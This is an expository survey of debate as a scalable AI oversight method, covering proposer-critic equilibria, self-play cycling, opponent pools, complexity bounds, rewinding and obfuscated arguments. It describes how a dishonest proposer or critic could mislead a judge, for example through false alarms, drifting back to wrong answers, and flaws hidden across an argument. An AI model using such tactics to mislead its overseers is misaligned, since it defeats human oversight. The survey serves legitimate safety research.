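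Suppose the critic in the example always thinks of the false alarm but notices W's real error in only a fraction *p* of debates. With replies, W's average score is then 0.75 − 0.43*p*, while C still gets 0.70, so C scores higher as long as *p* is above about 12%. This is much easier for the critic than the long halving debates, where it had to be right at every one of 40 splits. The proposer learns from its average reward over many debates, so the critic can discourage an error even if it finds that error only occasionally. But the threshold depends on the judge. If the false alarm left C at 0.50 after the reply instead of 0.70, the critic would have to find W's error in 58% of debates.

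### Nash equilibria and leader-follower equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Irving and colleagues hope that debaters will be honest in every Nash equilibrium of the debate game. They say they use this term instead of "optimal play" because players move simultaneously in some versions of debate, and because a model's limited capacity can make a game with full information behave like one with hidden information.

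In the worked example, a critic with limited capacity can cause both models to cycle between strategies. If the critic can't tell from reading a solution whether it is C or W, it has to use the same approach for both, either looking for real errors or raising false alarms. If it always raises false alarms, the proposer does better with W (0.75) than with C (0.70). If the proposer always gives W, the critic does better by looking for real errors. The proposer then switches to C, against which false alarms work better, and the cycle repeats.

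The game has no Nash equilibrium in fixed choices, but it has one in which the players choose at random. The proposer gives C about 84% of the time and W about 16%, the critic looks for real errors about 10% of the time, and the judge accepts about 71% of answers. Training could therefore reach the equilibrium exactly and still leave a proposer that gives the wrong answer about 16% of the time. If the critic could tell the two solutions apart, it would choose the best attack on each, and the proposer would do best by always giving C.

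In a leader-follower (Stackelberg) equilibrium, the leader commits to a strategy, and the follower sees it and responds as well as it can. The leader chooses its strategy with that response in mind. By von Neumann's theorem, this gives the same score as a Nash equilibrium in a finite zero-sum game where both players can randomise freely. The two scores can differ when the players have to choose from a limited set of strategies, such as neural networks of a certain size.

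Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the proposer the leader because their proof needs a fixed proposer. To show that a dishonest proposer can't do as well as an always-correct one, they have to construct a critic that runs the proposer repeatedly and needs only somewhat more computation than it does. An always-correct proposer can safely commit first because it wins against any critic in their protocol. They then prove that, under certain conditions on the arguments, the proposer answers almost all questions correctly in every approximate equilibrium where it is the leader. The theorem does not establish whether training will reach such an equilibrium.

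They recommend updating the critic several times for each update to the proposer. Suppose the proposer has just begun to give W, and the critic has become worse at finding real errors. If both models update at the same rate, W earns 0.75 and becomes more common before the critic improves. If the critic is updated several times first, it can relearn the genuine critique, and the proposer's next update then penalizes W.

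The extra updates take more computation, and they are harder to do when one network plays both roles, as in the experiments by Kenton and colleagues, because every update to the critic also changes the proposer. The extra updates also make the critic better at whatever the judge rewards. In the two-turn version of the example, a perfectly trained critic raises the false alarm against both solutions, and W wins. More critic training helps only if the condition on *V* already holds.

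Another reason for taking turns, according to the LessWrong author, is that training on simultaneous debates might end up at different Nash equilibria instead of one maximin strategy. This is less of a problem than it sounds because all Nash equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same expected score, and a player can take its strategy from any of them without lowering its guaranteed score. But equilibria with the same score may still differ in how honest the proposer is, and turn-taking does not rule that out either. Irving and colleagues raise a simpler concern, that simultaneous debate may be noisier or harder to learn.

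### How honest debaters could go back to lying

Irving and colleagues describe competition between the two models as a natural curriculum for training. A randomly initialised debater only has to beat another random debater, and the task gets harder as the opponent improves. But a model can learn to beat its current opponent without improving in general. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a blog post about a system that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors. An agent can switch from rock to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, beating its previous version each time but never getting any better.

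In 2018, Irving and colleagues described a similar cycle for debate. Both debaters learn to be honest and to point out flaws. Once neither of them lies, they forget how to point out lies. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while.

The numbers in the worked example, with replies, produce this cycle:

1. The proposer settles on C, because the critic would expose W.
2. The critic now sees only C. False alarms work better against C than genuine critiques do, so the critic makes fewer and fewer genuine critiques and loses the skill.
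3. With only false alarms to face, W scores 0.75 and C scores 0.70, so the proposer drifts back to W.
4. The critic relearns how to find W's error, W's score falls to 0.32, and the proposer returns to C.

When the proposer behaves honestly, the critic loses the practice it needs to keep the proposer honest. The harm depends on when training stops, since a developer who saves the proposer during the third step gets a model that gives wrong answers. The judge's verdicts may not reveal the problem, because the judge's acceptance rate rises from 0.70 to 0.75 during that step, which could look like progress.

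Irving and colleagues raised the cycle as a possibility but did not observe it. They knew of no theoretical reason to expect self-play to converge stably to optimal play. They suggested having agents play against a pool of opponents from earlier in training, but added that this is neither guaranteed to work nor always necessary. The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used such a pool, but later versions did not.

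### Training against past opponents

OpenAI used a simple pool of opponents to train OpenAI Five, its system for the video game Dota 2. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the agent played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against past versions. The aim was to avoid "strategy collapse", in which an agent needs only a few strategies to beat its immediate predecessor and forgets how to play against anyone else. Each win against a past version lowered that version's score in the pool. When the agent improved quickly, old opponents soon had very low scores, and when progress slowed, the agent faced a wider variety of them.

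In fictitious self-play, the more theoretical approach, the agent trains against a uniform mixture of all its past versions. In two-player zero-sum games, this mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium if the agent finds a best response to it every time. However, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that the agent may spend many games beating much weaker opponents and learn little from them.

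Prioritised fictitious self-play chooses opponents according to *x*, the agent's chance of beating them. One option weights each opponent by (1 − *x*)<sup>*p*</sup>, which favours the hardest ones. With *p* = 2, an opponent that the agent beats half the time appears 25 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time. Another option, *x*(1 − *x*), favours opponents about as strong as the agent, and reduces that ratio to just under 3.

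Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, compared these methods in a simplified setting with one map and one match-up. They rated the agents on the Elo scale used in chess. To measure forgetting, they took each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
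|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Past versions, uniform | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

The agent became strong when it played only against itself, but it lost some of its earlier skills. Playing only against its past versions reduced this loss but slowed learning. An even mix of the two did best on both measures. For debate, this suggests keeping the current critic in regular use and adding past critics, instead of replacing it with a pool of them.

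The full AlphaStar system also had agents that served only to expose weaknesses. Three main agents, one for each of the game's races, trained against themselves and past players. Three main exploiters played only against the current main agents, and six league exploiters looked for weaknesses in the whole league. The researchers periodically reset the exploiters so they would find new strategies. In the simplified setting, adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824.

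A main exploiter is quite similar to the critic in asymmetric debate, because it only has to find one opponent's flaws, not play well in general. Resetting, which is used on the exploiter, may also help the critic. A critic that has settled into raising false alarms could restart from an earlier version that still looks for real errors.

Besides a clever choice of opponents, AlphaStar needed a lot of computation and human game data. Each of the 12 agents trained on 32 specialised chips for 44 days, and the league grew to almost 900 players. The agents started by imitating human games, and training penalised them for moving too far from human play. The final system ranked above 99.8% of human players, and its league showed little sign of cycling, but later researchers report that some uncommon counter-strategies could beat its main agent.

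Unlike a game of StarCraft, where the rules determine the winner, a debate is decided by a judge who can be wrong. A pool of past critics can preserve their skill at finding errors, but it also preserves the tricks that worked on the judge. In the two-turn version of the example, W wins no matter how many past critics are in the pool, because the judge believes the false alarm every time.

### The noughts-and-crosses experiment

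The LessWrong author argues that developers have reliable algorithms for maximising a reward but not for maximin, at least for language models. AlphaZero, DeepMind's later program for Go, chess and shogi, plans ahead by searching through possible moves, but there are far too many possible sentences for a language model to do the same. To compare alternatives, the author trained small neural networks to play noughts and crosses. All the versions used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can change a model.

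- **No replay:** the current X player and the current O player face each other, and both then update. This was unstable and performed worst.
- **Mean replay:** the player faces four opponents drawn at random from a pool of saved checkpoints that includes the current version, and it maximises its average score against them. Progress was mostly smooth, with sudden extreme jumps and drops.
- **Min replay:** the player faces four opponents drawn in the same way, but trains only against the one that did best against it. This performed best.

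The author also tried "optimistic" updates, which combine the current update with the previous one to damp the players' tendency to chase each other.

Min replay is close to prioritised self-play with a very large *p*, restricted to a sample of four. The worked example shows why it might help. Suppose that only 10% of the saved critics can still find W's error. Under mean replay, W averages 0.707, narrowly beating C's 0.70. Under min replay, the proposer faces a critic that can find the error whenever the sample includes at least one, which happens 34% of the time. This lowers W's average to 0.60, so training favours C.

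The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about debate. Noughts and crosses has fixed rules for who wins, so the experiment can't show what happens when the strongest opponent is the one that best misleads the judge. The author ranks three training regimes in one very small game. Replay uses four opponents per update instead of one, so some of the improvement may come from the additional games. A computer can solve the game completely, so a stronger test would measure how often each trained player loses to a perfect opponent.

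In min replay, if each opponent plays only a few games, the one that seems strongest may just have been lucky. A sample of four opponents also becomes less likely to include the current one as the pool grows. With 100 checkpoints the chance is 4%, far from the even split that worked best in the StarCraft comparison.

The author expects the cost of saving checkpoints to limit replay for language models. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 100 checkpoints would need 14 terabytes. A large developer could manage that, but loading four past critics and running a debate with each one for every answer would probably cost more.

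### Learning when there are too many messages to list

Standard algorithms for learning to play repeated games do a calculation for every possible move in every round. That is impossible in debate, even if messages are only 1,000 bits long. In *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) ask whether players can still learn efficiently if they have an oracle, a subroutine that finds the best reply to what the opponent has played so far.

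Regret measures how well a player learns. External regret is how much more a player would have earned over all rounds by sticking to the single best move. If both players in a zero-sum game have low average regret, their average strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium.

An exact oracle, which always returns the best reply to past play, isn't enough to make learning possible. Earlier work showed that efficient algorithms with such an oracle can have regret that grows with the square root of *N*, the number of possible moves. With 1,000-bit messages, that square root is 2<sup>500</sup>. A player who always gives the exact best reply is predictable, and an opponent can take advantage of that. A smooth oracle makes learning possible by adding random noise to the scores before picking the best reply, which makes the choice less predictable when several replies are almost equally good.

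With a smooth oracle, regret after *T* rounds grows only as √(*T* ln *N*). For 1,000-bit messages, ln *N* is about 693, so average regret per round falls to about 0.1 after 70,000 rounds, ignoring the constant factor.

Chen and colleagues' main theorem also covers internal regret, which is how much a player would have gained by replacing one particular move with another every time it played that move. Their algorithm keeps both kinds of regret at the same level, with high probability, using about *T* log *T* oracle calls in each round. Low internal regret matters in games that aren't zero-sum, but Chen and colleagues note that low external regret is enough for ordinary debate. An older algorithm achieves that with one call per round.

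These results don't provide a stable training method for language models. The theorem counts each oracle call as a single step, but each call has to find the best reply to everything an opponent has ever written, which would mean training a new critic to perfection. The guarantee also applies only to average play over all rounds, and the latest version of each player may keep cycling. A developer who relied on the guarantee would have to keep all the past proposers and pick one at random for each question.

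Chen and colleagues also ran debates on 100 reading-comprehension questions, with GPT-3.5 as both debaters and the judge. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. After each round, the debaters received the judge's probability for each answer. The researchers added noise to these probabilities, made the debaters' wording more random, or did both.

All three changes raised the share of correct verdicts. Only the combination's increase was statistically significant, with a one-sided *p*-value of 0.045, and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for testing three changes. The researchers didn't update any model between debates, so the experiment shows at most that some randomness helps fixed models argue, and it doesn't test whether training is stable.

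## Certificates and how a critic checks them

In the worked example above, the judge could read the whole solution, but many certificates are too long for that. A coding agent may submit a record of every command it ran, and a scientific calculation may have millions of intermediate results. The judge can still reach a sound verdict if the critic shows it where to look. This works only if a proposer that gives a false answer must also make a false claim small enough for the judge to check, and the critic can find that claim.

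### Counting primes by halving

In the prime-counting debate described earlier, nobody writes out the full certificate, which would be a list of all the primes in the range. The table shows such a debate over how many primes there are from 1 to 128. The true answer is 31, but the proposer says 32.

| Disputed range and count | Proposer's counts for the halves | True counts | Critic picks |
|---|---|---|---|
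| 1–128: 32 | 18 and 14 | 18 and 13 | 65–128 |
| 65–128: 14 | 7 and 7 | 6 and 7 | 65–96 |
| 65–96: 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 81–96 |
| 81–96: 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 89–96 |
| 89–96: 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 93–96 |
| 93–96: 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 93–94 |
| 93–94: 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 93 |

After seven splits, the remaining claim is that 93 is prime. The judge finds that 93 = 3 × 31 and rejects the answer. At each split, the judge also checks that the proposer's two counts add up to the disputed count. Without this check, the proposer could give the true counts of 18 and 13 and still insist on 32. The check forces the proposer to include the extra prime in one of the two counts, though it can choose which one.

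The judge's work grows slowly with the size of the range, but the debaters' work grows quickly. An honest proposer needs the true count for every range the critic might pick, and the critic needs true counts to know which half's count is false. For the primes up to 2<sup>300</sup>, the judge could check 300 splits, but no known method could compute the counts on any existing computer.

### Cross-examination

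In cross-examination, the proposer writes out every step of its work and the critic points to one step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) builds on Barnes and Christiano (2020) and uses the method to measure how much of a debate the judge has to read. It represents a computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each turn one or two bits into a new bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is.

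For example, a bank might approve a payment if it is under the limit and the account is active, or if a manager has approved it and the signature is valid. As a circuit, this rule has two AND gates that feed into one OR gate. Suppose the payment is under the limit but the account is inactive, and the signature is valid but no manager has approved the payment. Both AND gates should output 0, and so should the OR gate. To report "approved", the proposer has to write 1 for the OR gate. That 1 contradicts the two zeros feeding into it, unless the proposer also writes a false 1 for one of the AND gates, which then contradicts that gate's inputs. The critic points to the wrong gate, and the judge checks its value against its inputs.

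The same reasoning applies to a circuit of any size. If every gate followed from its inputs, the final output would be correct, so a false output requires at least one false gate. The judge rejects the answer if the gate the critic names is false, or if the critic names the final gate and its value contradicts the proposer's answer. The second rule stops the proposer from writing out an honest calculation and then announcing the opposite result. An honest proposer always wins because the critic has no false gate to name.

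The judge reads log<sub>2</sub>(*size*) bits to learn which gate the critic means, where *size* is the number of gates. It then reads three more bits for the values of the gate and its two inputs, so the total is at most log<sub>2</sub>(*size*) + 3. For a circuit with 2<sup>20</sup> gates, or about a million, the judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits, and doubling the circuit adds one bit.

Debate query complexity is the smallest number of bits a judge must read for the honest side to be able to win every time. The count includes bits read from the question as well as the transcript, but the transcript can be any length. In the million-gate example, the proposer writes a million bits and the judge reads at most three of them. In prime counting, the proposer writes only a few counts and the judge reads them all.

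Debaters can also walk down a circuit from the final gate without writing out the rest. Suppose the proposer says that the circuit outputs 0, and the final gate is an AND gate. At least one of its inputs must then be 0, and the proposer points to it. If that input comes from an OR gate and the critic thinks it is really 1, the critic points to an input of the OR gate that is 1. They continue until they reach a bit of the original question, which the judge looks up. The judge reads the whole path, which has at most one bit more than the number of layers. For a circuit with a million gates, that is at most 21 bits if it has 20 layers and 1,001 bits if it has 1,000 layers, while cross-examination needs 23 bits in both cases.

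### How little the judge can read

Each bit a judge reads lets it choose between only two places to look next, so a judge that reads *k* bits can reach fewer than 2<sup>*k*</sup> different places across all possible debates. If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, the judge must therefore read at least log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits. Choosing at random where to look hardly helps, since a judge that may err a third of the time still needs log<sub>2</sub> *n* − 3 bits.

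For an input of a million bits, the argument above gives a minimum of about 20 queries. *Debate is efficient with your time* concludes that about 20 are enough, however hard the problem is, but cross-examination may need more. If the circuit has *n*<sup>3</sup> gates, or 10<sup>18</sup> for this input, the upper bound is 63 bits, which is still very little to read. The bigger problem is that the proposer would have to write out 10<sup>18</sup> values.

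It is hard to prove that any particular question needs much more than the minimum number of bits. Proving that a problem in NP requires log<sub>2</sub> *n* + 6 bits would also prove that it needs circuits of at least 8*n* gates, but the best lower bound proved for an explicit problem is about 5*n*.

The paper's main theorem is that when the number of bits the judge reads grows only in proportion to log *n*, debate can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length "advice" string that is the same for all questions of a given length. To prove that debate can settle every question in the class, the researchers start from the older PSPACE debate, in which the judge reads the full transcript and does a polynomial amount of checking. They then apply cross-examination to the judge's own work. The proposer writes out the calculation that the judge would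 have done, and the critic points to a mistake in it. To prove that debate can settle no questions outside the class, they use the fact that a judge who reads so few bits has only polynomially many possible courses of action, which all fit in a polynomial-length table that can serve as the advice.

This theorem assumes all-powerful debaters. The researchers leave open whether the bound holds when debaters have limited computing power or when some steps depend on human values, and whether debates between real language models would scale the same way. Bits are also a poor measure of human effort. It takes about 20 bits to pick out one gate from a million, or one sentence from a legal archive of a million sentences, but the gate takes a moment to check and the sentence may take a lawyer an afternoon.

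### When a step depends on a person

Nobody can write a circuit for a lawyer's judgement, so theorists represent it with an oracle, a black box that answers a question in one step. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses an oracle to stand for human judgement and other outside information, such as search results or sensor readings. Its motivating example is a model that drafts laws or contracts. Misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions, but paying experts to read an entire contract for every training example would be far too expensive.

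A theorem relativises if it stays true when everyone involved can question the same oracle, whatever the oracle answers. Cross-examination has this property because it treats an oracle's answer as one more step. For instance, the proposer might write that a lawyer would find clause 412 acceptable. If the critic disputes this, the judge asks a lawyer about clause 412, and nobody has to explain how lawyers decide.

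The theorem IP = PSPACE, which lets a judge settle PSPACE questions by questioning a single prover, does not relativise. Its proof turns logic into arithmetic by replacing "*A* and *B*" with *a* × *b* and "not *A*" with 1 − *a*. These formulas match the logic when *a* and *b* are 0 or 1, but the judge can also try other numbers, such as *a* = 7 and *b* = 12. A prover who lies about the final result has to defend a false polynomial. Two different polynomials of low degree disagree at almost every point, so a random test point will probably expose the lie.

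A lawyer can say whether clause 412 is acceptable, but not what the answer would be if a yes-or-no fact about the clause had the value 7, because there is no known formula for the lawyer's judgement. The problem extends beyond one proof. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras cite results from 1994 showing that IP = PSPACE is false once computations may use certain oracles, while the equality between debate and PSPACE still holds. The theory behind training has to allow for such oracles if training is to reward answers that depend on human judgement. This is the main theoretical reason for adding a critic.

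### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2018 theorem allows the honest side to do an exponential amount of work, which no real model can. Doubly-efficient debate puts limits on both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater may do only somewhat more work than it would take to solve the task, and the judge must do much less. The dishonest debater may have unlimited computing power, and the honest one must still be able to win. The definition uses two probabilities, *c* for completeness and *s* for soundness, with *c* > 1/2 > *s*:

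- If the true answer is yes, an honest proposer wins with probability at least *c* against any critic.
- If the true answer is no, any proposer wins with probability at most *s* against an honest critic.

The gap between *c* and *s* can start small, because repeating the debate widens it. If *c* is 2/3 and *s* is 1/3, the majority verdict of 51 independent debates is wrong less than 1% of the time.

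The simplest theorem covers deterministic oracles, which always give the same answer to the same question. Suppose a task takes *T* steps and *S* bits of memory. Ignoring constant factors, the honest debater then needs *T* log *T* steps and the judge needs *S* log *T*. For a task of a million steps, log *T* is about 20. The judge asks the oracle a fixed number of questions, however large *T* is. The honest side always wins, so *c* = 1 and *s* = 0.

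Real people are less consistent. The paper's main theorem covers stochastic oracles, whose answer to each question is random with a fixed probability. Suppose the proposer claims that 70% of lawyers would accept clause 412, when only 60% would. One lawyer's opinion can't settle this, and even 100 opinions leave a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Under suitable assumptions about the task, the theorem still guarantees that the honest side needs only polynomial work and that the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the computation. The assumptions are needed because a proposer could otherwise misstate thousands of probabilities by one point each, too little for the judge to notice at any step, and change the outcome of a computation that is sensitive to small errors. The researchers also formalised this theorem in Lean 4, which checks proofs by computer.

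The paper then considers tasks where the models must find a solution themselves and justify it in natural language, much as the proposer does in asymmetric debate. A person might need to make a huge number of judgements to check the whole justification. If such a check is possible in principle, a fixed number of human judgements is enough when the debaters compete.

In this theory, the proposer, the critic and the judge can all question the oracle. In training, the proposer and critic would instead predict what people would say, based on their pretraining and earlier debates, and only the judge would ask a real person. People would therefore have to answer only the judge's few questions, and a person might read just a handful of sentences from a contract, however long it is.

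The saving depends on how well the models predict human judgements. Under strict cross-examination, the critic can win by pointing to any wrong prediction, even one that makes no difference to the final answer. If an honest proposer has to predict 1,000 judgements and gets each right 99.9% of the time, it has only a 37% chance of getting them all right. A mostly accurate proposer could therefore lose most of its debates on long tasks.

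The honest critic has to be nearly as capable as the proposer, because its surest way to find a false step is to repeat the work and compare the results. The theorems guarantee that the critic has the resources to do this, which rules out obfuscated arguments, where neither side can find the flaw.

The proposer must also be able to write down its whole argument, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras call a key limitation. A model might correctly predict that a molecule will bind to a protein without having a step-by-step argument for it. Even when it has one, the argument can be very long. If a thorough human check would take 1,000 hours at 5,000 words an hour, the written argument would run to five million words for a single training example. The critic would have to read all of it, although the judge wouldn't.

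The three researchers would keep running the debate after training, without human judges. Users would trust the proposer's output unless the critic pointed out a flaw. The LessWrong author would drop the critic after training, so the proposer would need to have learned to give good answers even when no critic is there to attack them.

### Whether the judge can do without a critic

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object in *How to Avoid Debate* that debate assumes two equally capable models, one of them truthful, and that developers may not be able to count on either condition. The objection is fair, but the critic in asymmetric debate does not have to care about the truth. It has to be able to find real flaws, and the judge has to reward it for doing so. If the critic fails to find real flaws or colludes with the proposer, the guarantees no longer hold.

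A critic that knows where a flaw is saves the judge from having to check the proposer's work at random. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if a lawyer would accept all 1,000 of its clauses, and one clause is bad. If the judge asks about 20 clauses at random, it has a 2% chance of finding the bad one. To have a 99% chance, it must ask about 990. If the critic points to the bad clause, the judge needs to ask about only that one.

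Chen, Kalai and Xi cite a theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan showing that better questioning cannot solve this problem in general. If a computation's result depends on every answer from an oracle with random answers, the proposer can lie about any of them, so the judge has to check them all. Therefore, no interactive proof with a single proposer can be efficient for every computation that uses an oracle.

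The theorem allows for special cases. Chen, Kalai and Xi study robust computations, whose results stay the same if up to a fraction *ε* of the oracle's answers change. Suppose that a contract passes if more than half of 1,000 tenants call it fair, and 700 do. To make the contract appear to fail, the proposer would have to misreport at least 200 answers. If the judge then asks 20 tenants at random, it has about a 99% chance of catching at least one lie. In general, the judge needs roughly 1/*ε* checks, however many answers there are.

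In their protocol, the proposer first lists its answers to all the oracle questions in the computation. Given this list, the rest of the computation is ordinary mathematics, so the judge can use classical single-prover methods to check that the result follows from the list. The judge then checks a random sample of the answers against the oracle. When some questions depend on earlier answers, the judge must also check that the proposer asked the right follow-up. The proposer therefore sends checksums of its answers at the start, so that it can't adjust them to suit the judge's checks. With ten levels of follow-up questions, the judge needs about ten times as many queries. Another version avoids this increase, but it protects only against proposers with limited computing power.

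The researchers argue that results based on human judgement should be robust anyway, because people make mistakes. They suggest rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This reduces honest errors, but it doesn't help against a proposer that chooses where to lie. Suppose nine lawyers review each of the 1,000 clauses and the majority decides. To hide one bad clause, the proposer has to misreport five answers out of 9,000, or one in 1,800. With one lawyer per clause, it would have to misreport one in 1,000, so a random check is less likely to find a lie when nine lawyers answer. Software, proofs and contracts often fail because of a single flaw, and a critic is most useful for tasks like these.

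The other special case is an oracle that is itself a low-degree polynomial. A single query is enough here, for the same reason as in IP = PSPACE: a false polynomial is wrong almost everywhere. Any database can be extended into such a polynomial, but someone has to compute the polynomial's value at the judge's test point. That value depends on the whole database, so computing it for a database the size of the web would take a huge amount of work. Nobody has shown that human judgement has a similar structure. The researchers present the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

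In a 2025 post, Irving and Marshall of the UK AI Security Institute claimed that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The protocols for robust tasks suggest that a result only has to hold for the oracles and computations that matter in practice, some of which may have structure that a judge can use.

### Restoring the proposer to an earlier state

A developer can save an AI model's state, ask it a question, and then restore the saved state so that the model doesn't remember that question when asked another. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use this method in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* to check robust computations without a critic and without assuming that any model is truthful.

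The proposer works out a long record of its computation but doesn't send it. To see an entry, the judge restores the proposer to the moment when it had just finished the record and asks for only that entry. The proposer's answer can't depend on what else the judge has asked, so the proposer can't do better than if it had written down the whole record in advance. In cross-examination, the written transcript likewise prevents the proposer from changing its account.

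Guan and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Their oracle was a small classifier that uses only six pixels of an image and is right 59.4% of the time. The computation ran the classifier on many different sets of six pixels from one image and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a particular digit. The number of votes ranged from 256 to 2<sup>26</sup>, or about 67 million.

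The median robustness was about 0.31, so a false result would need false answers to more than 31% of the questions. The judge needs 77 queries to bring the probability of missing them all below 2<sup>−41</sup>, because 77 is the smallest *t* for which 0.69<sup>*t*</sup> is below that number. The judge's actual median was between 74 and 80 queries at every size. At the largest size, the judge made 840,000 times fewer queries than the whole computation would require and took about an eighth of the time. The proposer took about 60 times as long as the computation.

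These figures show how little work checking can take, but not that the proposer was useful. The researchers point out that the judge could have estimated the majority on its own by querying the classifier on roughly as many sets of pixels. They also chose 50 images for which the computation was fairly robust. A proposer becomes necessary when the computation processes the answers further or uses earlier answers to choose later queries, and the experiment included neither.

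The guarantee also fails if the proposer has any memory that the judge doesn't restore. This is a restriction for AI agents, which often write files and use websites. The restored proposer could read a note left on an outside server and learn what the judge has already asked. The experiment also didn't count the resources needed for saving and restoring, whereas a developer would have to copy a large model's state before each question.

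### Moving the critic inside the judge

Another paper appears to show that debate is no more powerful than a single proposer. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) ask whether a judge can check an answer based on confidential data without learning the data. For example, an employer may want to know that medical records support the conclusion "fit to work at heights" without seeing the records. They prove that this is impossible in general for tasks that use an oracle, even if the judge is allowed as much time as the original computation took.

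For example, suppose the proposer claims to have a secret drug molecule that passes every test in a series, and the only way to run a test is to submit the molecule's structure. If the judge never tests the molecule, it can't tell whether the proposer made up the results. A reliable judge must therefore test the molecule, which requires knowing its structure.

To extend this result to debate, the researchers construct a judge that runs the honest critic's program itself, exchanges messages with the proposer on the critic's behalf, and then gives its verdict. This leaves only a proposer and a judge. The proposer can't tell that the judge is running the critic, so the new protocol is complete and sound if the original debate was. The construction requires an efficient honest critic, as in doubly-efficient debate.

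The critic is still useful despite this collapse, because without it the judge has to do the critic's work. In the contract example, the critic may have to consider all 1,000 clauses to find the bad one, and the judge then asks a lawyer about it. The combined judge makes 1,001 queries, so reviewing the contract without a proposer would have been quicker. The collapse preserves correctness and privacy but doesn't keep the judge's number of queries small, and Chiesa and colleagues say that a second prover does make checking with few queries possible where one prover can't. The formal model also counts all queries equally, whereas in training the critic's 1,000 queries would be a language model's predictions and only the judge's one query would take up a lawyer's time.

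Debate also makes it harder to keep information private. If both debaters know a secret, the dishonest one can tell the judge, and if only the proposer knows it, the impossibility result applies. Developers who use debate to train models can't expect a critic to find the flaw in a medical assessment without access to the records, so they should assume that the critic and the judge will see whatever the certificate depends on.

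Chiesa and colleagues offer a way to avoid both problems. Suppose the oracle attaches a digital signature to each answer, which anyone can verify but only the oracle's operator can produce. The proposer can then use standard cryptography to prove that it holds a complete set of signed answers supporting its result, without revealing them. The judge needs no critic and asks the oracle only for the key that verifies signatures, and the computation need not be robust.

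The method works well if the oracle is a database or another model, provided the judge trusts the operator, who sees every query. It is much less useful if the oracle is a person, because the proposer needs a signed answer to every query in the computation and cannot substitute a model's prediction. For the contract, a lawyer would have to judge all 1,000 clauses and sign each answer, which is the work that debate was meant to avoid.

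## Flaws that neither side can find

Cross-examination requires the proposer to write out its whole argument. The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that when the argument is too long for that, the debaters have to split it into parts and expand only the disputed part, as in the prime-counting debate. This works if the critic knows which part is false.

An obfuscated argument is a false argument split into parts so that neither side can find the flaw. Even if both are certain that the conclusion is wrong, the critic can't show the judge where the argument fails.

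### Human debates about physics

Irving and others warned early on that playing debate well might take an impossible amount of computation. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater could often create this problem in ordinary language. In their experiments, one person argued for the correct answer to a physics question and another for a wrong one. The judges knew little physics. To qualify, they had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

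At first the dishonest debater could use simpler tricks, such as avoiding precise answers or using an ambiguous term and choosing its meaning later. The researchers changed the rules to block these tricks. Debaters had to state separate claims and argue about one disputed claim at a time, and whoever won the last round won the debate. A debater who chose the next claim lost a small part of the score, because otherwise the dishonest side could keep returning to the same question. To establish what an ambiguous term meant, a debater could question one of the opponent's teammates, who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement.

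The scoring also had to change. Suppose an honest debater says a claim is 98% likely and a dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge prefers whoever was closer, the dishonest debater wins whenever the claim is true, which is 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano switched to a scoring rule under which debaters do best on average by reporting what they believe.

None of these rules stopped obfuscated arguments, which are easiest to see in formal logic. Suppose a debater must defend a false claim *F*. The debater picks a statement *A* that seems about 50% likely and claims both that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. Exactly one of these claims is false. If *A* is true, the implication is false because *F* is false. If *A* is false, the implication counts as true because its premise is false. An opponent who doesn't know whether *A* is true can't tell which claim to attack. The debater can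 then defend each claim in the same way with a new statement, which gives four claims, then eight. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and only one is false.

In physics debates the method is looser. The debater picks a relevant subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about equally likely to be true or false if the answer is wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they studied, including ones about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. They saw no way to find the flaw except to check every step.

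An honest argument looks much like the dishonest one to the judge, because almost any step the judge checks in the dishonest argument is also correct. Barnes and Christiano wrote two honest arguments for comparison, each with around 30 steps and less than half of it expanded. The debaters' probabilities for individual steps were also close, and the widest gap was between 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable.

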